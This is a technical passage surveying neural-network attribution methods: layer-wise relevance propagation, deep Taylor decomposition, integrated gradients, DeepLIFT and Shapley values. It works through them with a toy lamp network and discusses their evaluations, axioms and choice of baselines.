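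In the two-ReLU network, the ReLUs output 1.5 and 0.5, and the brightness is 1.5 − 0.5. The alpha-beta rule with (1, 0) ignores the negative contribution and gives all the relevance to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$. That unit received 1 from the first control and 0.5 from the second, so the controls get 2/3 and 1/3. This looks like a sensible division of the light. The basic rule, with biases counted, gives a different result:

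| Source of the relevance | To $x_1$ | To $x_2$ | To the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, relevance 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, relevance −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The controls again get (0, 0), the same as with gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues proved in 2016 that the two methods always agree in networks of this kind. To see why, divide each unit's relevance by its output and call the result $c_j = R_j / a_j$. An active ReLU has $a_j = z_j$, so the basic rule becomes

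$$R_i = a_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij} c_j, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad c_i = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij} c_j.$$

This is the chain rule that backpropagation uses to compute the gradient. At the output $c = 1$, so at the input $c_i$ equals $\partial f / \partial x_i$, and the relevance is $x_i$ times the gradient. In a ReLU network, the basic rule therefore has every fault of gradient times input, including its failure to credit inputs whose effect on the output has saturated.

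Ancona and colleagues generalized the result to other nonlinear functions. The epsilon rule, with a negligible constant, follows the chain rule except that it replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, the slope and ratio are both 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it isn't. The hyperbolic tangent flattens out at high inputs, so at an input of 2 its slope is about 0.07, while the ratio is about 0.48. LRP therefore corrects for some saturation in older networks that use the hyperbolic tangent, even with its simplest rules.

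The result also depends on how the rule treats biases. If the basic rule leaves them out of the denominator, the two-ReLU network gives the controls (2/3, 1/3) after all. With biases counted, the gamma rule with $\gamma = 0.25$ gives about (0.39, 0.19), and the remaining 0.42 goes to the bias. A published LRP map is hard to interpret or reproduce without these details.

The alpha-beta result also depends on how a network computes the lamp's brightness. Gradient times input is the same for both networks because it depends only on the function they compute, but alpha-beta (1, 0) gives (0, 0) for one and (2/3, 1/3) for the other. This is a problem for someone who only wants to know how much light each control produced, since that doesn't depend on which network computes the brightness. The difference is easier to defend if LRP is meant to explain the computation, because the two networks do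 compute the brightness differently.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues chose their rules because they satisfied conservation and gave plausible maps. Five months later, Montavon, Bach and colleagues called that choice "mainly heuristic" and offered a derivation. They began with the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by a linear function. If the chosen point is a root $\tilde{x}$, where $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, the expansion divides the score among the pixels:

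$$f(x) \approx \sum_d \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_d - \tilde{x}_d).$$

A good root would be the same photograph with only the object removed. Finding such an image is slow for a deep network, and the search may end at one that looks identical to the original but that the network misclassifies. The linear approximation also leaves out part of the score.

Deep Taylor decomposition applies the expansion to one unit at a time, where finding a root is easy. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, give a short version. Assume that a unit's relevance is its output times a positive factor that is roughly constant, $R_j = a_j c_j$. Now reduce all the inputs that contribute positively by the same percentage until the unit's output just reaches zero, and use that point as the root.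 Each of those inputs has fallen in proportion to its own size, so its term in the expansion is proportional to $a_i w_{ij}^+$. The terms add up to $R_j$, which gives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}^+} R_j.$$

This is the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, also called the z⁺ rule. It assumes that a unit's inputs are zero or more, as they are after a ReLU. Pixels may have other ranges, which lead to a different root and so a different rule. For inputs with a minimum and a maximum value, Montavon, Bach and colleagues derived the zᴮ rule, which some researchers use at the input in place of the flat rule.

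The derivation explains why one network might need several rules, since its layers have different kinds of input. But it covers only part of how people use LRP. The proofs only cover networks with one hidden layer whose biases are zero or negative, which excludes the single-ReLU lamp with its biases of 1. In deeper networks, the factor $c_j$ is only approximately constant. The derived rules also produce no negative relevance, so they can't justify alpha-beta (2, 1), which Samek and colleagues recommended in 2016 partly because its heatmaps were sharp and nice-looking.

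### The pixel-removal test

Bach and colleagues wanted to test their maps without relying on visual inspection. If a map correctly identifies the pixels that matter, changing those pixels should lower the score quickly. They tried this on handwritten digits by reversing black and white at the pixels with the highest relevance. The score for the correct digit fell sharply, and 3s turned into 8s. Reversing pixels with relevance near zero hardly changed the score.

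Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to photographs. They compared LRP with gradient saliency and deconvolution on 5,040 images from each of three collections: ImageNet's 2012 contest set, and SUN397 and MIT Places, which both consist of scenes. For each image and method, they divided the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by the heatmap, and replaced them one by one with random values, starting with the most relevant. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, and repeated the process ten times to average out the randomness. They summarized the result as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

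$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle,$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of replacements and the angle brackets denote the average over images. A large value means that the score fell early.

LRP had the largest AOPC on all three datasets, followed by deconvolution. Gradient saliency had the smallest, and on SUN397 it did worse than replacing squares in random order. Samek and colleagues suggested that because the classifier had trained on MIT Places, SUN397 images lay in a region of the input space where its gradients meant little. LRP's maps also compressed into the smallest files, which they took as a sign of less noise.

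This paper was the first large numerical comparison of heatmaps, and it gave people a reason other than taste to prefer LRP. All five people who wrote it had also co-written the original LRP paper. They used other researchers' classifiers unchanged and kept LRP's published settings, which limits how far they could have tuned the result.

More importantly, Samek and colleagues did not compare LRP with gradient times input, which, like LRP, keeps the sign of each contribution. Gradient saliency discards signs, so it may rank evidence against the class highly, and replacing that evidence can raise the score. LRP's epsilon rule did slightly better than alpha-beta in their experiment, and with a small constant it is nearly the same as gradient times input in a ReLU network. Much of LRP's lead over gradient saliency may therefore come from keeping the sign and multiplying by the input, and little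 from the new way of propagating relevance.

### The horse classifier that read the label

The best-known argument for LRP is that it exposed a faulty classifier. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) named such classifiers after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but picked its answers by watching the questioner's body language.

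Researchers used LRP to compare two classifiers of PASCAL VOC photographs: a deep neural network and a model based on Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarizes local patterns in an image. Both recognized horses with excellent accuracy. LRP, which works for both types of model, showed that the neural network relied on the horse and rider. The Fisher-vector classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed the tags, although the collection of 9,963 images had been in use for years.

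Lapuschkin and colleagues then checked the explanation by editing the pictures. When they cut out the tag, the Fisher-vector classifier's horse score dropped considerably, while the neural network's stayed almost the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector classifier changed its answer from car to horse. The case is convincing because these edits confirm the fault without relying on LRP, though they don't show that only LRP could have found it.

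Reading heatmaps one by one is slow, so the team also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which computes LRP maps for a whole data set and groups similar ones. For the horse pictures it found four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles and other riding equipment. SpRAy also showed that the neural network recognized airplanes partly by the padding added to make pictures square, which for airplanes was mostly plain blue. The team had missed this fault when they inspected maps by hand. SpRAy needs a map for every image, so a fast attribution method is an advantage.

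### Who used LRP, and with what software

LRP came mainly from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the nearby Technical University of Berlin, with partners in Singapore and Seoul. Largely the same researchers wrote the founding paper, the papers introducing the pixel-removal test and deep Taylor decomposition, the Clever Hans study and the 2020 review, which they describe as "a slightly biased point of view". They also taught the method, for example in Samek and Müller's *Tutorial on Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017).

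By 2016, researchers had applied the method to text documents, facial expressions and electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity. Samek and colleagues' overview from that year lists these applications as successes, but its references show that members of the Berlin groups had co-written all three studies. The studies are therefore stronger evidence that the method could be applied widely than that outsiders had chosen it. *What is relevant in a text document?* illustrates one attraction of the method, its ability to explain both a neural network and an older word-counting classifier.

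Later work applied LRP to human gait, tissue samples and the climate, which has a large literature of its own. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* gives scientists a reason to use LRP. They often choose linear models because they can read off how much each variable contributed, and LRP offers the same kind of answer for a neural network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes a version of the composite recipe, with the epsilon rule for the final layer and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers.

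The inventors of LRP released the LRP Toolbox early, with versions for Python, Matlab and Caffe, a deep-learning framework of the time. Kohlbrenner and colleagues used the toolbox alongside iNNvestigate, a toolbox for Keras and TensorFlow that also offers competing methods. Zennit brought LRP to PyTorch, and its *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet* is a walkthrough for two standard image networks. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes a package for the statistical language R that includes LRP.

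LRP is fast once the software is in place. In the 2020 review's benchmark, it produced about 204 explanations per second for VGG-16, a 16-layer image network. Integrated gradients, which needs many gradients per explanation, produced 5.8, and occlusion produced 2.4.

### What held it back

A user of LRP has to choose a rule for every layer, and often a constant for it. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) calls LRP more intricate to implement for this reason. The choices also affect the conclusions. Böhle (2019), who applied LRP to brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, listed sensitivity to the model and to the settings of the computation among LRP's limitations. Later tests of faithfulness showed a more basic problem, which is that some of the rules can give similar maps whatever the upper layers of the network have learned.

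LRP's rules assume a plain sequence of weighted sums, ReLUs and pooling steps, so researchers have to devise new rules for other architectures, work that gradient methods mostly avoid. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) describes a rule for layers that rescale each unit's output by its neighbors' outputs, and the gates of recurrent networks needed other rules. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) modifies the rule for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, because their nonlinear functions can output negative numbers. Even where the software runs on a new architecture, the results may be worse. In the 2020 review, LRP did less well in the pixel-removal test on ResNet-50, a network with connections that skip layers, than on the simpler VGG-16.

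## Integrated gradients

LRP can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, and the gradient's attributions vanish when the output saturates. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to avoid both problems. The method takes ordinary gradients at many points between a baseline and the input, so that some of them come from before the output saturates. The three worked at Google and had posted a forerunner, *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, in November 2016.

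### Requirements before methods

Before integrated gradients, researchers had mostly proposed a method and then tested it, either by removing the pixels it ranked highest or by checking whether its map fell on the object. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted both tests. An image with pixels removed may look unlike anything in the training data, and the network's score may drop for that reason alone. A map that falls outside the object may still be correct, because the network may really use the background. They could not think of a test that separated errors in the method from errors in the model or the effects of altering the data, so they started with properties that any attribution should have, which they called axioms.

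| Requirement | Definition | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If input and baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution | Gradient, gradient times input, deconvolution, guided backpropagation |
| Dummy (a second part of sensitivity) | A feature on which the function doesn't depend gets zero | Guided backpropagation, in a later test |
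| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions | DeepLIFT and several LRP rules |
| Completeness | Attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ | Gradient, gradient times input, occlusion |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs | Gradient saliency, because it takes absolute values |
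| Symmetry | Two interchangeable features with equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline get equal attributions | Paths that move such features at different speeds |

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" treats sensitivity and implementation invariance as fundamental axioms and criticizes earlier methods for violating one or the other. Its counterexample for the gradient is saturation, shown with a function of one variable that stops increasing once the input passes a threshold. Beyond that threshold the gradient is zero, so the input receives no attribution even though raising it from the baseline changed the output.

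For the other methods they built a pair of networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)).$$

The outputs of $f$ and $g$ are equal for every input. When $x_1 = 3$, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 2 lowers the output from 2 to 0, yet deconvolution and guided backpropagation give $x_2$ an attribution of zero at every input. This happens because the signal propagated back to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is never positive, and both methods discard negative signals.

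DeepLIFT passes the sensitivity test but gives the two networks different attributions. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), it gives (1.5, −0.5) for $f$ and (2, −1) for $g$, while integrated gradients give (1.5, −0.5) for both. LRP's basic rule with biases counted also gives both networks the same attributions, because it equals gradient times input in a ReLU network, but the LRP variant that Sundararajan and colleagues tried does not.

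They defended implementation invariance by pointing out that training can arrive at different parameters for the same function, depending on where it starts, and that the explanation shouldn't depend on which parameters it reaches. As with LRP and the two lamp networks, this argument is weaker if the aim is to explain the computation itself.

Wang and colleagues warn that satisfying axioms like these may not be enough to make an explanation meaningful or useful. Later impossibility results made this limit precise.

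### Averaging gradients along a path

The attribution of feature $i$ is

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha.$$

The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A computer replaces the integral with an average:

1. Choose a baseline $x'$ and the output to explain.
2. Take $m$ evenly spaced points on the straight line from $x'$ to $x$.
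3. Compute the gradient at each point by ordinary backpropagation.
4. Average the $m$ gradients, feature by feature.
5. Multiply each average by $x_i - x'_i$.
6. Check that the results add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. If they are too far off, increase $m$ and repeat.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. On the straight line, the output depends only on $\alpha$, and its rate of change is $\sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_i - x'_i)$. Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change in output, $f(x) - f(x')$, and the $i$-th term of the sum integrates to $a_i$. The formula still holds if the path only crosses kinks in a ReLU network, but it fails when the path runs along a kink. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the gradient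 is undefined at every point.

For the lamp, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5) turns both controls up together, with the first always at twice the setting of the second. Their sum is $1.5\alpha$, which reaches the cap at $\alpha = 2/3$. Up to there the gradient is (1, 1), and after that it is (0, 0), so the average is 2/3 for each control. Multiplying by the distances 1 and 0.5 gives attributions of

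$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3},\; \tfrac{1}{3}\right),$$

which add up to the brightness of 1. Both versions of the lamp network get this result, because the gradients depend only on the function.

The completeness check shows whether $m$ is large enough. With ten points, six fall below the cap, so the attributions are 0.6 and 0.3, and their sum is 10% short of the total. With 100 points, they are 0.66 and 0.33. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the total, though a translation network required 100 to 1,000. Each point requires another backward pass.

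### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues had posted another fix for saturation, DeepLIFT, in May 2016. It also compares the input with a baseline, which they call a reference, but it does so for each unit in the network. DeepLIFT runs the network once on each and records how much every unit's output changed. It then distributes the change in the final output among the input features in a single backward pass.

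The sweep works with multipliers, which are like derivatives for large steps. For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight. For a ReLU or another function $\sigma$ of one variable, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule divides the change in output by the change in input:

$$m = \frac{\sigma(z) - \sigma(z')}{z - z'}.$$

The multipliers along a route through the network multiply together, and those of separate routes add up, as in the chain rule. In the single-ReLU lamp, the recorded values are:

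| Quantity | At (0, 0) | At (1, 0.5) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - x_1 - x_2$ | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| ReLU of that | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Brightness | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ReLU's multiplier is its change in output divided by its change in input, −1/−1.5 = 2/3, although its slope at the input is zero. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so their product is 1 and each control also has a multiplier of 2/3. Multiplying by the controls' changes of 1 and 0.5 gives (2/3, 1/3), the same as integrated gradients.

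The attributions agree because, with only one layer of ReLUs, the input to each ReLU changes at a constant rate along the straight path, so the Rescale ratio is exactly the average slope. With more layers, the input to a later unit may rise, stop and fall, and the ratio no longer equals that average. This is why $f$ and $g$ above have different DeepLIFT attributions.

DeepLIFT also avoids the jump that gradient times input makes at a threshold. For a unit that outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$, with a baseline of 0, DeepLIFT gives an attribution of 0.1 at $x = 10.1$, while gradient times input gives 10.1.

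### The function min

In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues argued that the Rescale rule and integrated gradients both give misleading attributions for the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$. For the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight path from the baseline to the input. It therefore gets all the credit, even though the output would have been 0 if $x_2$ had stayed at 0.

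Their remedy, the RevealCancel rule, separates the positive change $\Delta^+$ arriving at a unit from the negative change $\Delta^-$. It then averages the effect of each over the two orders in which they could arrive. For the positive part this is

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\sigma(z' + \Delta^+) - \sigma(z')\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\sigma(z' + \Delta^+ + \Delta^-) - \sigma(z' + \Delta^-)\bigr],$$

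and the negative part works the same way. A network can compute the minimum as $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At (1, 3) the ReLU receives changes of 1 and −3, and the rule gives them effects of 0.5 and −0.5 on its output. Each feature ends up with an attribution of 0.5. This is a small-scale version of the averaging in the Shapley value.

Sundararajan and colleagues discussed the same function and the same two answers, and called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one. The integrated gradients answer suits someone looking for the bottleneck, since raising $x_2$ alone would not change the output. The equal split suits someone who asks which features the output needed. Integrated gradients are awkward here because they give all the credit to $x_1$ at (1, 1.01) and all of it to $x_2$ at (1.01, 1), although the inputs and outputs are almost the same.

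Shrikumar and colleagues tested RevealCancel on handwritten digits by erasing up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, to turn one digit into another. When they chose the pixels with RevealCancel, the network's score for the target digit rose more, relative to its score for the original digit, than with any other backpropagation method they tried. Integrated gradients did no better than gradient times input, which suggests that saturation was rare in that network.

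Their second test used artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters, into which they had inserted patterns that two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, bind to. A network learned to detect the GATA1 pattern, the TAL1 pattern and the presence of both. For the task that required both, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes assigned no positive importance to a strong TAL1 pattern. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. The Rescale rule worked better in the convolutional layers, because RevealCancel assigned importance to units that had picked up only noise. Because they had inserted the patterns themselves, they knew where the relevant parts of each sequence were, which is not known for photographs, although a trained network need not use every copy of a pattern.

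### One framework for four methods

By 2017 researchers could choose among gradient times input, the epsilon rule of LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, each with its own notation. Ancona and colleagues showed that the first three share one basic calculation, which runs backpropagation and multiplies the result by the input or by its difference from a baseline. They differ in the number they use for the slope at each nonlinear function. Integrated gradients uses the true slope but averages the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input.

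| Method | Factor at each nonlinear function | Multiplied by | Single-ReLU lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $\sigma'(z)$ | $x_i$ | (0, 0) |
| Epsilon-LRP | $\sigma(z)/z$ | $x_i$ | (0, 0) |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | $(\sigma(z) - \sigma(z'))/(z - z')$ | $x_i - x'_i$ | (2/3, 1/3) |
| Integrated gradients | $\sigma'(z)$, with the gradient averaged over the path | $x_i - x'_i$ | (2/3, 1/3) |

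The formulas show that epsilon-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and its nonlinear functions pass through zero. For a linear model with a zero baseline, all four methods agree. The framework also let programmers run epsilon-LRP or DeepLIFT in TensorFlow, Google's deep-learning library, by overriding the slope of the nonlinear functions instead of writing new layers.

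DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed closely in the team's experiments, except in networks that multiply signals together, as the gates of recurrent networks do. Their example is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, which outputs 4 at (3, 2). This form of DeepLIFT attributes 4 to each feature, for a total of 8, so it violates completeness. Integrated gradients attribute 8/3 to $x_1$ and 4/3 to $x_2$, which sum to 4.

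Ancona and colleagues extended completeness to parts of the input so that they could compare the methods by experiment. An attribution satisfies their condition, sensitivity-$n$, if, for every set of $n$ features, the attributions in the set add up to the change in output when those features are set to zero. They proved that none of these methods can do this for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot represent interactions between features. To measure how close each method came, they zeroed 100 random feature sets of each size for about a thousand inputs per data set and correlated the summed attributions with the actual changes in output.

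Occlusion did best for very small sets, as expected of a method that removes one feature at a time. For larger sets, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did better. For example, when one network classified a picture of a handwritten zero, integrated gradients put high values on the empty middle of the digit and occlusion did not. Removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect, because the middle pixels matter much only when many are removed together. On Inception V3, a large photograph classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of a change.

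### Cost sharing and the uniqueness claim

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that few methods meet their requirements. Their argument comes from the economic problem of dividing a project's cost among customers when the cost depends on all their demands. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a solution in 1974. It scales all the demands up together from zero and charges each customer the average cost, along the way, of one more unit of that customer's demand, times the number of units demanded. Integrated gradients is the same calculation with features as the customers and zero as the baseline.

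The Aumann–Shapley theory treats each player as negligibly small. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, question how well this assumption fits a model with a limited number of features, any of which can have a large effect.

The claim has two steps, both of which turned out to be wrong as stated. The first is that only path methods, which integrate the gradient along a straight or curved path from the baseline to the input, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. The second is that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

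Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found the error in the first step. Sundararajan and colleagues had relied on a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman, which assumes that more demand never lowers the cost and that nobody's share is negative. A network's output can go down as well as up, so attributions must be free to be negative, and then the theorem no longer applies. Paths that double back also satisfy the four requirements. On the lamp, take this detour:

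$$(0,0) \to (1,0) \to (1,1) \to (0,1) \to (0,0.5) \to (1,0.5).$$

The second control goes up while the lamp is already at full brightness and comes down when that control is the only source of light. The attributions, 1.5 and −0.5, add up to 1, but the negative value implies that the second control darkens the lamp, which it can't do.

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding a requirement, non-decreasing positivity, under which no attribution may be negative if the output never falls as features move from the baseline toward the input. Only path methods whose paths never double back, and averages of such methods, meet all the requirements. These averages include the Shapley value, which Sundararajan and colleagues had acknowledged as an exception.

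Lerma and Lucas disproved the second step in 2021 by constructing other paths that preserve symmetry. Symmetry only concerns features with equal values, so it doesn't constrain the attributions for the lamp at (1, 0.5). For example, each feature's schedule along the path can depend on how far it has to travel, with the first control moving as $\alpha$ and the second as $0.5\alpha^2$. Two features with the same start and end still move together, as symmetry requires, but the lamp's attributions become about 0.73 and 0.27. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn rule out such schedules by requiring that a feature's attribution stay the same when its units change, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Among single paths that don't double back, only the straight line then remains.

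Integrated gradients have been proved unique, but under more requirements than the 2017 paper listed. A user who thinks an equal split is the right attribution for the minimum function has no reason to accept all of them.

### The choice of baseline

None of these theorems determines which baseline to use, and the choice can change every attribution. If both lamp controls are at 1 in the baseline, the lamp is fully lit at both the baseline and the input, and both controls get an attribution of zero.

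Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline that scores near zero and represents a complete absence of signal. They used a black image for photographs and, for text, zeros in place of the embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents words. They warned against searching for any image with a low score, because a tiny, carefully designed change to an unrelated picture can give it a low score, and the attributions would then include artifacts of that picture.

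A black baseline has the same weakness as the hidden baseline of gradient times input, since black pixels always get zero attribution. Lundstrom and colleagues mention a network that identifies a blackbird, where the bird's black pixels can get no credit. A white baseline causes the same problem for white objects. A tutorial on the TensorFlow website averages the results for a black and a white baseline.

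Erion and colleagues took this further in 2021 with expected gradients, which average over many baselines drawn from the training data:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\bigl[a_i(x, x')\bigr], \qquad \sum_i a_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\bigl[f(x')\bigr].$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of baselines. Their reason was that black and white images are unlike anything the network saw in training. For the lamp, suppose half the baselines are (0, 0) and half are (0, 0.5). The second kind gives attributions of (0.5, 0), so the averages are about 0.58 and 0.17. Their sum, 0.75, is the brightness of 1 minus the average baseline brightness of 0.25. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the other requirements carry over in a similar way. DeepSHAP similarly averages DeepLIFT's attributions over several baselines and, according to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, approximates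 Shapley values.

Choosing a collection of baselines to average over can be easier to justify than choosing a single baseline, but it doesn't make the result neutral. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, object that randomly chosen images are unrelated to the one being explained and so add noise. They also report that researchers have not agreed on the best baseline.

In some fields, the subject matter suggests a baseline. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, trained a network to recognize physical activity from recordings of the heart's electrical signal. Cardiologists compare a recording with one taken at rest, so the team used a recording of the person sitting as the baseline. A baseline of zeros would not correspond to any possible condition of the heart.

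That created a new problem, because the two recordings may start at different points in the heartbeat. Subtracting one from the other then produces differences that have nothing to do with exertion. The team therefore slid the resting recording along by up to one heartbeat and chose the position where it matched the other recording best:

$$s = \arg\max_{p} \left| \sum_k t_k\, b_{k+p} \right|,$$

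where $t$ is the recording to explain, $b$ is the resting one and the index wraps around after one heartbeat. The highest attributions fell on the P and T waves, the small bumps before and after the main spike of each beat. The resulting explanation has a plain meaning, which is how the recording differs from rest.

### Changes to the path

Other researchers altered the path, mostly to reduce noise. The gradient is zero on the last third of the lamp's path, so that stretch adds nothing. In a large network, the output may be just as flat along the path while the derivatives for individual pixels are still nonzero. Their contributions cancel in the total but leave specks on the map. Guided integrated gradients, proposed in 2021, moves the pixels with the smallest derivatives first. Another variant starts from a blurred copy of the image.

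Zhuo and Ge use the network to construct both the path and the baseline. They change the image step by step until the network's internal representation of it resembles that of an image from another class, then integrate the gradients along that path. Their map of a Doberman covered the whole body, while a map made with a black baseline left out the dark fur. But the steps are small changes designed to alter the network's response, which is close to what Sundararajan and colleagues had warned about in a baseline.

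*Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) addresses duplicated features. If a model uses only the largest of several identical columns, integrated gradients give all the copies equal credit, so they can fill the top of the ranking and crowd out everything else. Over several rounds, the method selects the top features, fixes them at their input values and recomputes integrated gradients for the rest. This suits someone who wants a short list, though the paper concedes that someone who wants an attribution for every feature may prefer the equal shares.

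### Uptake

Integrated gradients require only a model's gradients, so a short loop can compute them for almost any neural network. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) cites this independence from the network's structure as the method's advantage over others, but notes that the maps are often noisy. Ready-made code also became available, for example in the TensorFlow tutorial and the Captum library for PyTorch.

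The 2017 paper also showed a range of uses. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the attributions concentrated on a few spots that looked like lesions in the retina, positive around the edges and negative inside. In a network that classifies questions, "how many" correctly counted as evidence for a numerical answer, but the name "Charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, several atoms had identical attributions despite being bonded to different neighbors. Sundararajan and colleagues examined the network's design and found that it combined the features of atoms and pairs of atoms incompletely, so it couldn't tell those atoms apart. This is their best example because they confirmed the fault without relying on the attributions. The examples show what the method could do, but they all come from its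 inventors and aren't evidence that others adopted it.

Other researchers adopted integrated gradients. Getnet and colleagues describe two earlier uses on heart recordings, one of which combined the method with LIME to explain the detection of irregular heartbeats. They call it one of the most widely used methods of its kind, and Axiotis and colleagues at Google Research attribute its wide use to "simplicity and usefulness". Both teams give impressions of how widely it is used rather than counts, but neither puts the axioms first among the reasons.

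DeepLIFT has been applied to genomics since the 2016 preprint, and the 2017 paper tested it on DNA. Genomics also offers good baselines. Shrikumar and colleagues used either the average frequency of each DNA letter or several shuffled copies of the sequence, which keep its letters but destroy its patterns. Averaging over the shuffled copies is the same idea as expected gradients, which came four years later.

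Some fields adopted methods that don't satisfy all the axioms, such as Grad-CAM and LRP in medical imaging and climate science. Integrated gradients also don't work for collections of decision trees, the usual models for much tabular data. The output of these models stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, then jumps. Their gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist, so averaging it along a path gives zero for every feature.

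## SHAP and the Shapley value

Integrated gradients need a gradient, so they can't explain decision trees. The Shapley value needs only a model's outputs, so it works with any model. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of players earns together. In an attribution, the features are the players, and the Shapley value divides the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction among them.

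### Averaging over orders

The calculation starts from a value function $v(S)$, which states what the model outputs when only the features in the set $S$ are known. For the lamp, the simplest choice is to keep the known controls at their settings and turn the others off. With the controls at (1, 0.5), this gives

$$v(\varnothing) = 0, \quad v(\{x_1\}) = 1, \quad v(\{x_2\}) = 0.5, \quad v(\{x_1, x_2\}) = 1.$$

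The features then join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in output when it joins. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over all orders.

| Order of joining | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 |

For a set $N$ of $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

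$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Shapley proved that this is the only rule with all four of the following properties. Three are completeness, symmetry and dummy, stated for players instead of features. The fourth, additivity, means that if two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games.

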